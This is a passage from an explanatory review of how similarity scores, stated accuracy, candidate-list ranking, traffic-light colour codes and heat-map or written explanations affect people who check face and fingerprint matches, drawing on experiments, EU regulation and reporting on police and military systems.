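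Students did significantly better with labels than they had without help when the stated accuracy was 95% or unknown, but not when it was 70% (p = .056). Performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of labelled block. The odds of a correct answer were 17% lower with a stated accuracy of 70% than with 95% when the label was right, and 44% higher when it was wrong. This pattern fits the expected trade-off, but neither difference was significant when the researchers tested it separately.

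The 44% gain in the odds applied to far fewer pairs than the 17% loss, because the algorithm was right on 178 pairs and wrong on 14, or nearly 13 right labels for each wrong one. If greater scepticism lowers people's accuracy on the right labels by one percentage point, their accuracy on the wrong ones must rise by almost 13 points for overall accuracy to stay the same. The same arithmetic applies to any display that makes operators more sceptical of all labels. A similarity score could avoid this problem by directing their doubts to a few pairs.

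In the unknown-accuracy block, 40 of the 94 students outperformed the algorithm, compared with 30 when they believed it was 95% accurate. But 30 students also outperformed it in the block without help, so these figures are not good evidence of successful teamwork.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that there is no advantage in telling users how accurate a system is. Carragher and Hancock's results support this, since their participants did about equally well whether they knew the system's accuracy or only that "most" of its answers were right. In both experiments, people saw enough pairs to form their own impression of the system. An operator who has just started work, or who rarely finds out whether a decision was correct, might find the figure more useful.

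An overall accuracy figure can also mislead, because accuracy depends on the photographs. FaceNet was right on about 93% of the pairs that Kokje and colleagues used, which showed carefully cropped faces photographed minutes apart. On the Kent photographs in Ng's pilot study, its performance was equivalent to roughly 68% accuracy. An operator who had learned the 93% figure but was working with photographs like the Kent ones would trust the system far too much. A more useful figure would be how often the system has been right at similar scores with photographs of similar quality, but none of these experiments displayed that.

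The table lists the effect of each display in these experiments. A dash means that the main text of the study gives no comparison.

| Experiment | What people saw | System errors | Accuracy | Criterion | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock | Label and score, or label alone | 2 in 84, both near the threshold | Gain 2.4 points larger with score, not significant | Neither display shifted it | – |
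| Mueller and colleagues | Score or label | None | Same sensitivity | Leaned less towards "match" with score | Followed the score; flat with label |
| Ng, pilot study | Dissimilarity score or no help | Frequent | Lower sensitivity with score | No difference | – |
| Ng, labels with and without scores | Label and dissimilarity score, or label alone | Half of the matches | No difference | – | No difference in trust |
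| Kokje and colleagues, added score | Label and percentage, or label alone | 12 in 160, mostly near the threshold | 1.13 points higher with score; no gain on wrong labels | – | More certain with score |
| Kokje and colleagues, score on request | Label, with score always shown or on request | 12 in 160 | No difference | – | – |
| Kokje and colleagues, stated accuracy | Label, with system accuracy given as 95%, 70% or unknown | 14 in 192 | No significant difference between the three | – | – |

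## What do scores do to the choice from a list of candidates?

An operator who compares one pair of faces decides only whether they match, while one with a candidate list has to decide whether the person sought is on it and, if so, which candidate it is. Scores might help with both decisions, but they might also make an innocent person look like a better match than he or she is.

### Everybody on the list looks like the person sought

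If the person sought is not on the list, choosing anyone from it is a mistake. If the person is on it, the operator can still make a mistake by choosing someone else or concluding that nobody matches.

Every extra face is another chance to pick an innocent person. Suppose an operator wrongly accepts only one lookalike in 50, which would be an excellent result on single pairs. With eight lookalikes on the list, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. With 50 it is 64%. (This treats the judgements as independent. Real operators also compare the candidates with one another, which might make them more careful or might tempt them to settle for the best available.)

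Larger databases also contain closer lookalikes, and some police searches cover tens of millions of images. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, cite earlier work showing that as a database grows, the scores of the wrong candidates rise while those of the right person hardly change. For their own experiment, on witnesses, they searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs, took the most similar wrong person from each, and put that person in a line-up with five others. The larger the collection, the more likely participants were to pick the innocent person, and the more confident they were in that choice. Those participants worked from memory, whereas an operator has the picture on the screen, but both have to deal with the same lookalikes.

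Better algorithms make the operator's task harder still. Argueta and colleagues describe a study by Clothier and others in which people did worse with lists from newer algorithms than from older ones, whether or not the right person was on the list. This fits the finding by Edakoth and colleagues that people are worst at rejecting the false matches with the highest scores.

The order of the candidates in a list also gives the operator a cue that a single pair does not. The top candidate has the highest score, but its rank does not show how high that score is. It may be a near-certain match or only the best of a poor set.

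The best argument for showing scores on candidate lists comes from the National Physical Laboratory's searches, in which every right candidate scored higher than any wrong one. An operator who knew what score separated the two groups could have told from the top score alone whether the person was on the list. Without knowing that threshold, the operator would have learned little more from the score than from the rank.

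### Longer lists, more mistakes

Early research on candidate lists measured how well people do with the faces alone. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues ran an algorithm on more than a million Australian passport photographs and kept the eight most similar faces for each applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants saw the candidates in random order and without scores.

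With 18 seconds per list, students got 47.6% of the lists right and ordinary passport officers 48.1%. Somebody who answered "not there" every time would have got 50% right but caught no fraudulent applicants. Seven specialist facial examiners got 69.1% right. They missed the applicant about as often as everybody else, but were much less likely to pick the wrong person.

In an older experiment by Bruce and colleagues, which White, Dunn and colleagues use for comparison, people choosing from ten faces made errors only about 30% of the time. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, while the passport photographs were often taken years apart, which explains some of the difference. But the age of the photographs cannot explain the errors people made when the applicant was absent. White, Dunn and colleagues suggest that the algorithm found more convincing lookalikes in a database of a million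 than researchers could find by hand in a small one.

One of the study's unexpected results supports this. Participants were slightly more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the algorithm could draw lookalikes for a Caucasian applicant from far more faces.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length of the candidate list, up to 100 faces. With lists of 100, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers picked more innocent people, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly. Reviewers who had searched without finding a match seemed to resort to guessing.

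A shorter list would reduce those guesses, but it might leave out the person sought. In a test on 1.6 million police photographs, the algorithm that White, Dunn and colleagues used put the right person among the top eight in about 90% of searches, so a list of eight would have missed that person in roughly 10%. In the Robert Williams case, the Michigan State Police analyst chose the ninth of 243 candidates, according to Argueta and colleagues. A list of eight would have excluded Williams, although the analyst might then have picked somebody else.

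### Rank as a cue

The Michigan analyst passed over eight higher-ranked candidates, so operators do not always choose the top-ranked candidate. The best evidence on how much rank influences them comes from fingerprint identification.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, added 3,680 candidate lists to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and the examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, which made 55,200 comparisons. About half of the lists contained the matching print. The researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and gave the same print to different examiners in different positions, so that any difference in how examiners treated it would be due to its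 position.

The full project report by Dror and Wertheim (2011), *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, shows that examiners spent significantly longer on the matching print when it was at the top of the list than when it was anywhere else, even at the bottom, where the recorded time included submitting the finished list.

Examiners failed to identify the matching print in 26% of cases when it was at the top of the list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom, but these differences could easily be due to chance. In quick comparisons, however, examiners were more likely to miss the match if it was lower down, and the difference shrank as they took more time.

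Examiners also made 49 false identifications, which clustered in the first two places on the list. Too much trust in the ranking may explain this, but so may the similarity of the prints. Apart from the inserted match, the candidates were still in order of similarity, so the prints at the top were also the ones most easily mistaken for a match.

Similarity could still explain these errors, although Dror and Wertheim reply that it cannot, because some occurred in lists where the true match was lower down. The marks were of medium or low quality, and an examiner who failed to recognise the true match could still have mistaken the most similar of the other prints for it. Many of the errors may also have been misclicks, because in 37 of the 49 cases the examiner had declared more than one match in the same list, even though a list could contain at most one. The remaining 12 still clustered near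 the top, but none of them came from a 20-candidate list that contained the true match.

A follow-up experiment with new prints provides better evidence. The researchers shuffled the candidates in some lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity, and false identifications still clustered at the top of the lists. However, there were only 31 false identifications, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

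In the shuffled lists, the matching print's score also fell by about half on average. Examiners missed the matching print more often than in the unshuffled lists (p = .004), but it is unclear whether the lower rank or the lower score was responsible. A third experiment shuffled lists again and found no such effect on misses (p = .57). The position of the matching print also did not significantly affect how long examiners spent on it.

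Both follow-up experiments also tested scores directly by spreading them further apart in some lists. This did not significantly change how often examiners missed the matching print. In the third experiment, examiners spent longer on matching prints that had higher scores, so the scores probably affected where they looked, but had no clear effect on their decisions. This was a mild test, because a wider spread exaggerates the differences between candidates without making a wrong one look right.

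Paying attention to rank can be reasonable. In the main experiment, the matching print was as likely to be at the bottom of the list as at the top, so rank did not help examiners find it. In real casework, though, most matches are at the top, as Dror and Wertheim acknowledge, and an examiner who concentrates there will usually save time without losing accuracy. They therefore do not conclude that agencies should hide the ranking, although other researchers have since proposed hiding scores and shuffling lists.

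### Scores assigned at random

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of showing scores with a list of faces in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They recruited 149 Americans online and asked them to compare a security-camera image of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants read that a higher score meant the algorithm had rated the face as more similar, but the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

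Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then said which candidate, if any, had committed the crime. In a separate task with another robber and three other faces, the candidates appeared with random biographical details instead of scores. The right-hand column below shows each candidate's share of the choices among people who picked someone (110 in the score task and 84 in the biography task).

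| Information beside the face | Similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed the ratings by up to a point but had no visible effect on the choices. A criminal record raised the rating by only about 0.4 of a point compared with service in the Coast Guard, but the candidate who had one was chosen more than half the time.

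With 110 choices, chance could move the top-scoring candidate's share by about nine percentage points either way. The experiment therefore rules out an effect as large as that of the criminal record, but not a smaller one that would still matter in police work. The comparison between the two tasks is also imprecise because the faces were White in the score task and Black in the biography task, and most participants were White. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that people may be easier to sway when they compare faces of another race, or that a story may be more persuasive than a number.

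The question may have contributed. Participants had to say who committed the crime, and someone might reasonably think that a man with robbery convictions is more likely to have committed a robbery, whatever his face looks like. A similarity score is relevant only to the face. All three scores were also high, so participants may have taken 84 as a good match too.

Even the effect on ratings may have arisen partly because people favoured whichever face came first. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Working systems also list the highest score first, so the result is still relevant to operators, but it does not show how much of the effect would remain if an agency kept the ranking and removed the numbers.

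Many participants were not paying close attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors when judging six statements about the candidates they had just seen. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude the rest but kept them. Careless participants usually weaken an effect, so the change in ratings is more impressive because it appeared despite them, but the lack of a change in choices is less informative.

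The experiment lacks two comparisons that matter for real searches. First, no group saw the same faces without scores. In the score task, 74% of participants accused an innocent man. High scores on all three candidates may have encouraged them to pick somebody, but the experiment can't show this without that comparison. Second, no list included the robber. Real scores are usually higher for the right person, so an experiment with random scores and only innocent candidates can measure the harm scores do, but not how much they help people find him.

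### Can operators ignore a percentage?

Italian police use a system called SARI Enterprise, which searches a database of more than ten million images. Every search returns 50 candidates ranked by similarity, each with a percentage, but the system never declares a match. The operator can click on a face to see it beside the camera image. Officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages, which works only if people can ignore a number they can see.

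Naser, Tessitore and colleagues tested this assumption with a copy of the system in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. Their 180 participants, mostly in their twenties and without training, studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. They did this ten times, and the face was in five of the lists. The researchers randomly divided them into nine groups of 20, which differed in how the candidates were shown (in a grid, in columns of four or one at a time) and in the use of percentages (none, percentages with an explanation, or percentages that participants were told to ignore).

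Percentages had no significant effect on overall accuracy (p = .22). The table shows how often participants picked somebody from a list that did not contain the face they had studied.

| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Told to ignore percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |
| Average of the three | 31% | 38% | 40% |

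The bottom row shows seven more false identifications per hundred lists with percentages than without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published figures are compatible with anything from about three fewer to about 17 more per hundred, so the result is not evidence that percentages are harmless.

The results for faces shown one at a time are more worrying. The false identification rate was 24% without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when participants were told to ignore them. A 28-point gap between two groups of 20 would be hard to attribute to chance if it were the only comparison, but it is by far the largest gap within any one layout, and in the grid the group told to ignore the percentages made the fewest false identifications. The test of whether the effect of percentages depended on the layout was not significant (p = .08). Each rate also comes from only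 20 people with five lists each, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

When the faces appeared one at a time, the instruction to ignore the percentages led participants to check more but did not make them more accurate. They opened the side-by-side view about 47 times over the ten lists, compared with about 27 times in the other two groups. They got 48% of the lists right, compared with 58% for those who saw percentages without the instruction and 65% for those who saw no percentages.

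The evidence is too weak to support Naser and colleagues' conclusion that telling operators to disregard the numbers is "psychologically untenable". In the grid, the participants told to ignore the percentages made fewer side-by-side comparisons and got 73% of the lists right, the best result of the nine groups. The researchers point out that people who made more comparisons tended to be less accurate, and suggest that the effort of ignoring the numbers led people to use a poor strategy. It is at least as likely that people who were unsure of the face checked more often and also made more mistakes.

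The results are harder to apply to police work because SARI operators work from a picture, while these participants had to memorise the face and could see it again only by opening the side-by-side view. Some of their checking was probably just to refresh their memory. People with a fading memory of a face may also rely on a percentage more than an operator who can look at the picture again.

It is also unclear how much the percentages helped people find the right person. When the studied face was in the list, participants found it 61% of the time without percentages, 54% with them and 58% when told to ignore them, averaged over the layouts. None of these differences was significant. Naser and colleagues built the lists with AdaFace, a modern algorithm that would normally score a second photograph of the same person well above photographs of other people. If it did here, participants could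 have found most of the faces by following the percentages, but they evidently did not follow them.

Layout had a clearer effect than percentages. Participants got 67% of the lists right with the grid, compared with 56% when candidates appeared four at a time and 57% when they appeared one at a time. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, because research on eyewitnesses suggests that this discourages people from choosing whoever looks most similar. But police line-ups usually contain only a few faces, so the advice may not apply to a list of 50.

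Many real users are untrained, like the participants, which makes the participants' lack of training less of a limitation. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. The results may still not apply to specialists, since the facial examiners in the Australian study did far better than everyone else and chose the wrong person less often. But the fingerprint examiners' response to rank suggests that experts are not always immune to such influences.

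### Why ratings changed more than choices

The clearest effect of scores on lists is that people rate a face as more similar when a higher number appears beside it. This did not affect their choices, and the reason is less clear. If Stewart and Kukucka's participants had picked the face they rated highest, the candidate scored 98 should have received nearly half of the choices, by a rough calculation from the average and spread of the ratings, but it received about a third.

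Perhaps the score influenced people's ratings more than their perception of the faces. Somebody who sees "98" beside a face may rate it 5 instead of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but then look at the faces again when deciding whom to accuse. Another possible explanation, from Dror and Wertheim, is that a bias may add weight to one side but change the decision only when the evidence is already close to the examiner's threshold. If so, scores should affect choices mainly in difficult cases. The experiments on faces included too few cases to test this.

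A better experiment would use real scores from a good algorithm, include lists with and without the right person, randomly assign operators to see the scores or not, and vary rank and score separately. Until someone runs one, it remains uncertain whether scores improve or worsen the final choice from a list. They might lead operators to choose innocent people more often, or help them recognise that nobody on the list is a good match.

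A score that changes how alike two faces look to the operator could do harm even if it never changes which candidate the operator picks. Suppose a specialist tells a detective who has not seen the list that a candidate's score is high and that the two faces look very alike. The detective may treat these as two separate pieces of evidence, although the score may have made the faces look more alike to the specialist.

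## Do green, amber and red work better than a number?

A traffic-light display converts the similarity score into a colour before the operator sees it. Green usually stands for a strong match, red for a clear mismatch and amber for a result that needs another look. No published experiment seems to have compared such a display with a numerical score in face or fingerprint matching, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of warning.

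### Cutting the scale twice

A match label divides similarity scores into two groups at the match threshold, while a traffic-light display divides them into three. With cut-offs at 0.4 and 0.7, for example, scores of 0.7 or above appear green, scores below 0.4 appear red, and the rest appear amber.

If a traffic-light display uses one colour for every score above 0.70, the operator can't tell 0.71 from 0.97, although the first is much more likely to be an error. Scores of 0.69 and 0.71 get different colours even though they are practically the same result. However, the operator can read the display at a glance and doesn't need to know the developer's scale. One algorithm may give a strong match 0.41 and another 6,800, but an agency can set the thresholds so that amber means much the same on both.

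The agency that sets the match threshold would normally set these cuts too. Where they belong depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that admitting an impostor does 20 times as much harm as a needless second look, and that a second look always exposes an impostor. If p is the chance that the traveller is an impostor, a second look is worthwhile when

20 × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

The cut-off between green and amber should then be the score at which about one traveller in 21 is an impostor. Real officers miss some impostors and reject some genuine travellers, so a second look is less valuable and the best amber band is narrower.

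### What amber adds

Suppose a gate makes 10,000 checks and 100 of them involve impostors, far more than a real gate would see. If the agency uses only green and red, 150 of the 220 checks that would have shown amber show green instead, including 8 impostors. The other 70, including 12 impostors, show red.

| Display | Colour | Checks | Impostors | Share who are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | Green | 9,700 | 5 | 0.05% |
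| Three colours | Amber | 220 | 20 | 9.1% |
| Three colours | Red | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| Two colours | Green | 9,850 | 13 | 0.13% |
| Two colours | Red | 150 | 87 | 58% |

An amber result raises the chance that a traveller is an impostor from 1 in 100 to 1 in 11. An officer who took amber to mean "probably an impostor" would usually be wrong, but waving every amber case through would admit a fifth of all impostors. Moving doubtful cases into amber also makes green safer and red far more reliable.

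An amber result doesn't show the operator whether the check would have been green or red on the two-colour display. Impostors account for 5% of the amber checks that would have been green and 17% of those that would have been red.

Whether amber reduces mistakes depends on how well officers judge the faces. The next table covers the case where they accept every green result, reject every red one and decide the amber ones by eye. The second row uses the error rates of the passport officers tested in Sydney. The third row uses those of Edakoth and colleagues' untrained reviewers on the highest-scoring false matches.

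| Who judges the amber cases | Impostors admitted | Genuine travellers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (two colours, always followed) | 13 | 63 |
| People as accurate as the Sydney officers | 8 | 17 |
| People as accurate as the untrained reviewers | 9 | 71 |

The Sydney figures are probably too optimistic, because those officers saw recent photographs and fairly weak lookalikes, whereas the amber category would contain the pairs that people also find hard. At the reviewers' error rates, the agency would admit four fewer impostors but reject eight more genuine travellers, and its staff would have to examine 220 pairs of faces.

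### A yellow link that needs an official

EU Regulation 2019/817 sets out a colour code for the multiple-identity detector, which searches the EU's border, visa, asylum and criminal-record systems for people recorded under more than one identity. The detector links the records it finds, and *CHAPTER V Multiple-identity detector* defines four colours for the links.

| Colour | Who assigns it | Meaning |
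|---|---|---|
| White | Computer or official | One person, with matching details or a legitimate reason for different ones |
| Yellow | Computer | The records conflict and an official has to check them |
| Green | Official | Two different people |
| Red | Official | Unjustified use of an identity or travel document |

Green here means that the records belong to different people, but at a passport gate it would normally mean that the faces match. An official who used both systems could easily confuse the two meanings.

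A yellow link appears when, for instance, the fingerprints or faces match but the names do not, or the names match but the biometric data differ. A very strong biometric match can therefore produce a yellow link, so yellow isn't quite the same as amber in a traffic-light display either. The file that stores each link includes the databases concerned, the responsible authority and the date, but no similarity score.

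The regulation makes yellow a clear instruction to look again. When border officials check a yellow link on an entry record, they must start in the traveller's presence and consider the traveller's explanation, if possible within 12 hours. Even a red link cannot by itself have legal consequences for anyone.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/333* (2023) is meant to limit the number of yellow links, because they burden travellers and officials. Its rules for comparing names cover former names, surnames at birth and aliases, so a change of name on marriage need not produce a yellow link.

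The same rules require logs of each link's colour before and after the manual check. An agency could use these to count how many yellow links turn red, the real equivalent of the amber row in the invented example. But the count would depend on the officials' accuracy, because the logs record their conclusions, not people's true identities.

### Colours that order an action

Israeli soldiers in the occupied West Bank have used a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and compare their faces with a database. The app flashes in different colours, according to the Washington Post investigation that revealed the programme (carried by Stars and Stripes, 2021). Amnesty International says commanders in Hebron have told soldiers since 2020 to register as many Palestinians as possible with the app.

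The Express Tribune's *Israel using facial recognition surveillance in Palestinian city* explains the colours, based on what six soldiers told Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony. Red means soldiers should arrest the person, yellow means they should detain the person while they consult a superior, and green means the person may go.

In WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*, a reporter on the story describes these colours as part of the profile that comes up after a photograph has matched. They do not measure how alike two faces are. If the app matched a passer-by to the wrong profile, the soldier would see the other person's colour, and a false match to somebody marked red would look the same as a correct one. Yellow brings in a superior for a second opinion, but a superior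 who relies on the same profile may never ask whether it belongs to the person in the street.

The colours in the South Wales police vans had the same weakness, because a single colour cannot show both why the police want somebody and how good the match is. When the match to a dangerous suspect is poor, officers should be cautious about the suspect but also doubt the match, so a display would need to show the danger and the match quality separately. The right action also depends on what is at stake. A 9% chance that a traveller is an impostor may justify a second look at a passport, but hardly an arrest.

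### Experiments with graded alarms

In research on control rooms and cockpits, a likelihood alarm is a warning that also indicates how likely the problem is to be real. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people carry out a tracking task while judging from four numbers whether a signal was present. They concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental workload. The experiment had only four participants.

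Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test. Sixty people managed a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected a container every eight seconds. Half saw green or red lights, and half saw green, amber or red. Both systems flagged 68 containers in every 100, but the three-colour system showed 52 of these as amber. Its red alarms were right 88% of the time and its amber warnings 29%, while the two-colour system's red alarms were right 43% of the time.

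Some participants had to decide from the light alone whether to repair a container. Others could first open a picture that settled the question.

| Response | Red, two colours | Red, three colours | Amber, three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, with no picture available | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Opened the picture | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Repaired without opening the picture | 1% | 63% | 1% |

People with three colours made fewer wrong decisions, but only when they did not have the picture. When they had it, the third colour still saved them from checking many of the red alarms. People with three colours also completed more orders correctly, with or without the picture.

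The version with the picture is closer to face matching, because the operator can also look at the faces. But the picture gave a definite answer, and comparing two unfamiliar faces often doesn't. Wiczorek and Manzey describe an earlier experiment by Bustamante in which checking still left at least 12% uncertainty. Checking helped people with a two-level alarm but not those with a graded one, perhaps because they thought they already had enough information from the graded alarm.

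### More colours or a better threshold?

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students displays with two, three or four colours in the same simulated plant, without the picture. The four-colour display split the doubtful cases into amber warnings, which were right half the time, and yellow warnings, which were right 18% of the time. The students knew these figures and had practised with feedback.

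The last two columns below are estimates for 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, calculated from the students' responses and the accuracy of each colour.

| Display | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours | Red 38 of 68 | 22 | 14 |
| Three colours | Red 16 of 16, yellow 12 of 52 | 11 | 13 |
| Four colours | Red 16 of 16, amber 12 of 18, yellow 1 of 34 | 9 | 10 |

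The estimates fit the published tests, in which both graded displays significantly reduced needless repairs but neither significantly reduced missed faults. At a passport gate, a needless repair corresponds to stopping a genuine traveller and a missed fault to admitting an impostor. The experiment is therefore better evidence for shorter queues than for better security. It also did not replicate the earlier gain in the ordering task.

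Students with four colours treated yellow almost like green, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the benefit came from a stricter threshold rather than the extra colours. *Do we really need more stages?* (2020), from the same laboratory, tested this with 60 students by adding a two-colour display that turned red only at the level where the four-colour display turned amber. The added display's red alarms were correct 69% of the time.

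Students using this stricter two-colour display had the highest sensitivity and missed significantly fewer faults than those using any other display, even though the system itself missed more faults. They trusted its alarms enough to act on them, whereas students with the ordinary two-colour display ignored many correct alarms. The three-colour display was not significantly better than the ordinary two-colour one.

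An agency should therefore check that its match threshold is sensible before it adds an amber band. The London trials of live facial recognition support this, since a slightly higher threshold would have removed most of the mistaken stops. But the laboratory result is harder to apply where operators can see the faces, because the students had no evidence except the alarm and so had no good grounds for overruling a reliable one.

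Graded alarms do not always make up for a poorly set threshold. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that a low threshold, which produced more false alarms, made people worse at their other tasks, and that grading the alerts by likelihood did not offset this. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the alert levels in a related study by Wickens and Colcombe represented distances between aircraft rather than the likelihood of a conflict.

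### Telling friend from enemy

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested graded displays on a task closer to recognising a face. Thirty-six American soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets, watched a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The analysis included 29 of the soldiers.

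In one condition, the system drew only a box around the figure. In the others, it added its estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown as either a bar or a row of ten dots. At 75%, the bar was three-quarters full and eight of the dots were filled. The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, though they had expected the displays to reduce errors and the dots to work best. The displays did affect decisions about figures that wore clear camouflage but started far away. With only the box, soldiers were wrong in 18% of their "enemy" answers and 38% of their "friendly" ones. With the dots, they were wrong in 33% and 37%, respectively.

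Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the system when a target is hard to see. Soldiers mistook friends for enemies more often and were no better at recognising enemies, so any added trust did not help. The estimates are imprecise, and the increase may be smaller than it looks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing uncertainty on a display makes people more careful.

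### From alarms to faces

The nearest evidence from face matching comes from Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, which show how people responded when the system gave no verdict on some pairs and labelled them "unresolved" in yellow. The researchers did not compare colours with scores or reserve yellow for borderline pairs.

When students checked each pair carefully, they were 21 percentage points more accurate on different-person pairs with a yellow label than with a wrong one. On same-person pairs, they were 8 points more accurate with yellow than with a wrong label, but 11 points less accurate than with a correct one. In the invented example, turning the 220 doubtful checks amber would remove 8 misleading green labels from impostors and 58 misleading red ones from genuine travellers, but it would also remove 142 correct green labels from genuine travellers. If officers responded as the students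 did, they would catch one or two more impostors. They would also reject about 11 more genuine travellers overall, with about 16 more rejected among the 142 who lost a correct green label and about 5 fewer among the 58 who lost a misleading red one.

Real impostors are also much rarer than in the example. If they made up one traveller in 1,000 and the cut-offs stayed the same, only about 1% of amber checks would involve an impostor, instead of 9%, and the share for red would fall from 94% to 60%. The students in the chemical plant ignored nearly all yellow warnings that were right 18% of the time, with good reason, because a missed fault left them no worse off than a needless repair. At a border, a missed impostor may do much more harm, but officers seldom find out that they have missed one, so they may soon learn to treat amber as green.

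## Does showing the compared facial features help?

An amber light prompts an officer to look again without showing where, so some displays also indicate the features behind the system's result. For fingerprints, a display can mark matching points on the two prints. For faces, it can list facial parts, colour the regions that affected the score (a heat map) or explain the result in words.

Fingerprint points are the easiest of these features to check. They mostly mark places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and an examiner can see whether each one appears in both prints and in the same position relative to the others. A neural network's face template, however, is a set of numbers, none of which stands for the nose or an ear, and the similarity score depends on all of them together. Finding out which parts of the face affected the score takes further calculation or a second system.

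### How to make a heat map

One method is to cover parts of the face and measure how the score changes. The software compares the two complete photographs, then covers one region of one photograph with a grey patch and computes the score again. It repeats this for every other region and colours each region according to how much the score changed.

Suppose two photographs score 0.60 and the match threshold is 0.50.

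| Region covered | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and eyebrows | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Nose | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Mouth | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Chin | 0.65 | +0.05 |

The eyes and eyebrows get the strongest colour because without them the pair's score would fall below the threshold. Covering the chin raises the score, so the chin counted against a match. A map that marks only similarities would leave the chin blank, although it may be the part the operator most needs to examine.

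*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2024) uses a more elaborate version. The software covers the face with many random patterns, which requires many comparisons, then calculates how closely the score correlates with whether each point was visible. According to *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024), many popular methods take much longer than the face check itself, and some explain only "accept" decisions. Methods that explain only "accept" decisions would not help the referrals officer at a British passport gate, who sees only the passengers the gate has rejected.

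Heat maps can also mislead about how the system works. If both eyes carry much the same information, covering either one may hardly change the score, and the map will make the eyes look unimportant. *Found in Translation* (2025), which tests the effect of altering regions of a face, cites evidence that networks trained on faces respond to the face as a whole. A patch over the mouth may therefore change how the network processes the rest of the face. *Frequency Matters* (2025) points out that networks also use frequency patterns in the image that people cannot perceive, so an operator would not see them even when looking at the area the map highlights.

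A system that calculates its score from small patches of the face avoids some of these problems because the map follows more directly from that calculation. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) tests this approach with patches as small as 28 by 28 pixels.

### Convincing explanations of false matches

Researchers often test whether a heat map is faithful, meaning it marks the regions that affected the score. In a deletion test, for example, they remove the most strongly coloured regions first and measure how quickly the score falls.

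A map can pass this test even when the match is false. Two strangers may get a high score because their eyes are very similar, and the map will correctly highlight the eyes. The operator agrees that they are alike and feels reassured, but has only rechecked the evidence that produced the false match. The map doesn't show how many other people have similar eyes. It also can't show a mole that disappeared when the algorithm shrank the image.

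Written explanations have the same weakness. They usually come from a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. *VerLM* (2026) presents one built for faces, which can give a short summary or a detailed account of the differences. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models on 200,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person. Each model gave a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a justification.

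Estrada-Real and colleagues then looked at some of the models' most confident errors. In one false match, the model Gemma produced a score of 0.92 and an explanation that the eyes, nose and mouth were "nearly identical". The researchers judged this explanation specific and grounded in the images, although the answer was wrong.

Sometimes an explanation did expose an error. Two models wrongly rejected a genuine pair, partly because the faces seemed to differ in gender. One of the photographs contained a second person, and an operator who read the explanation might well realise that the models had compared the wrong face. These cases were hand-picked, so they do not show how often an explanation would help.

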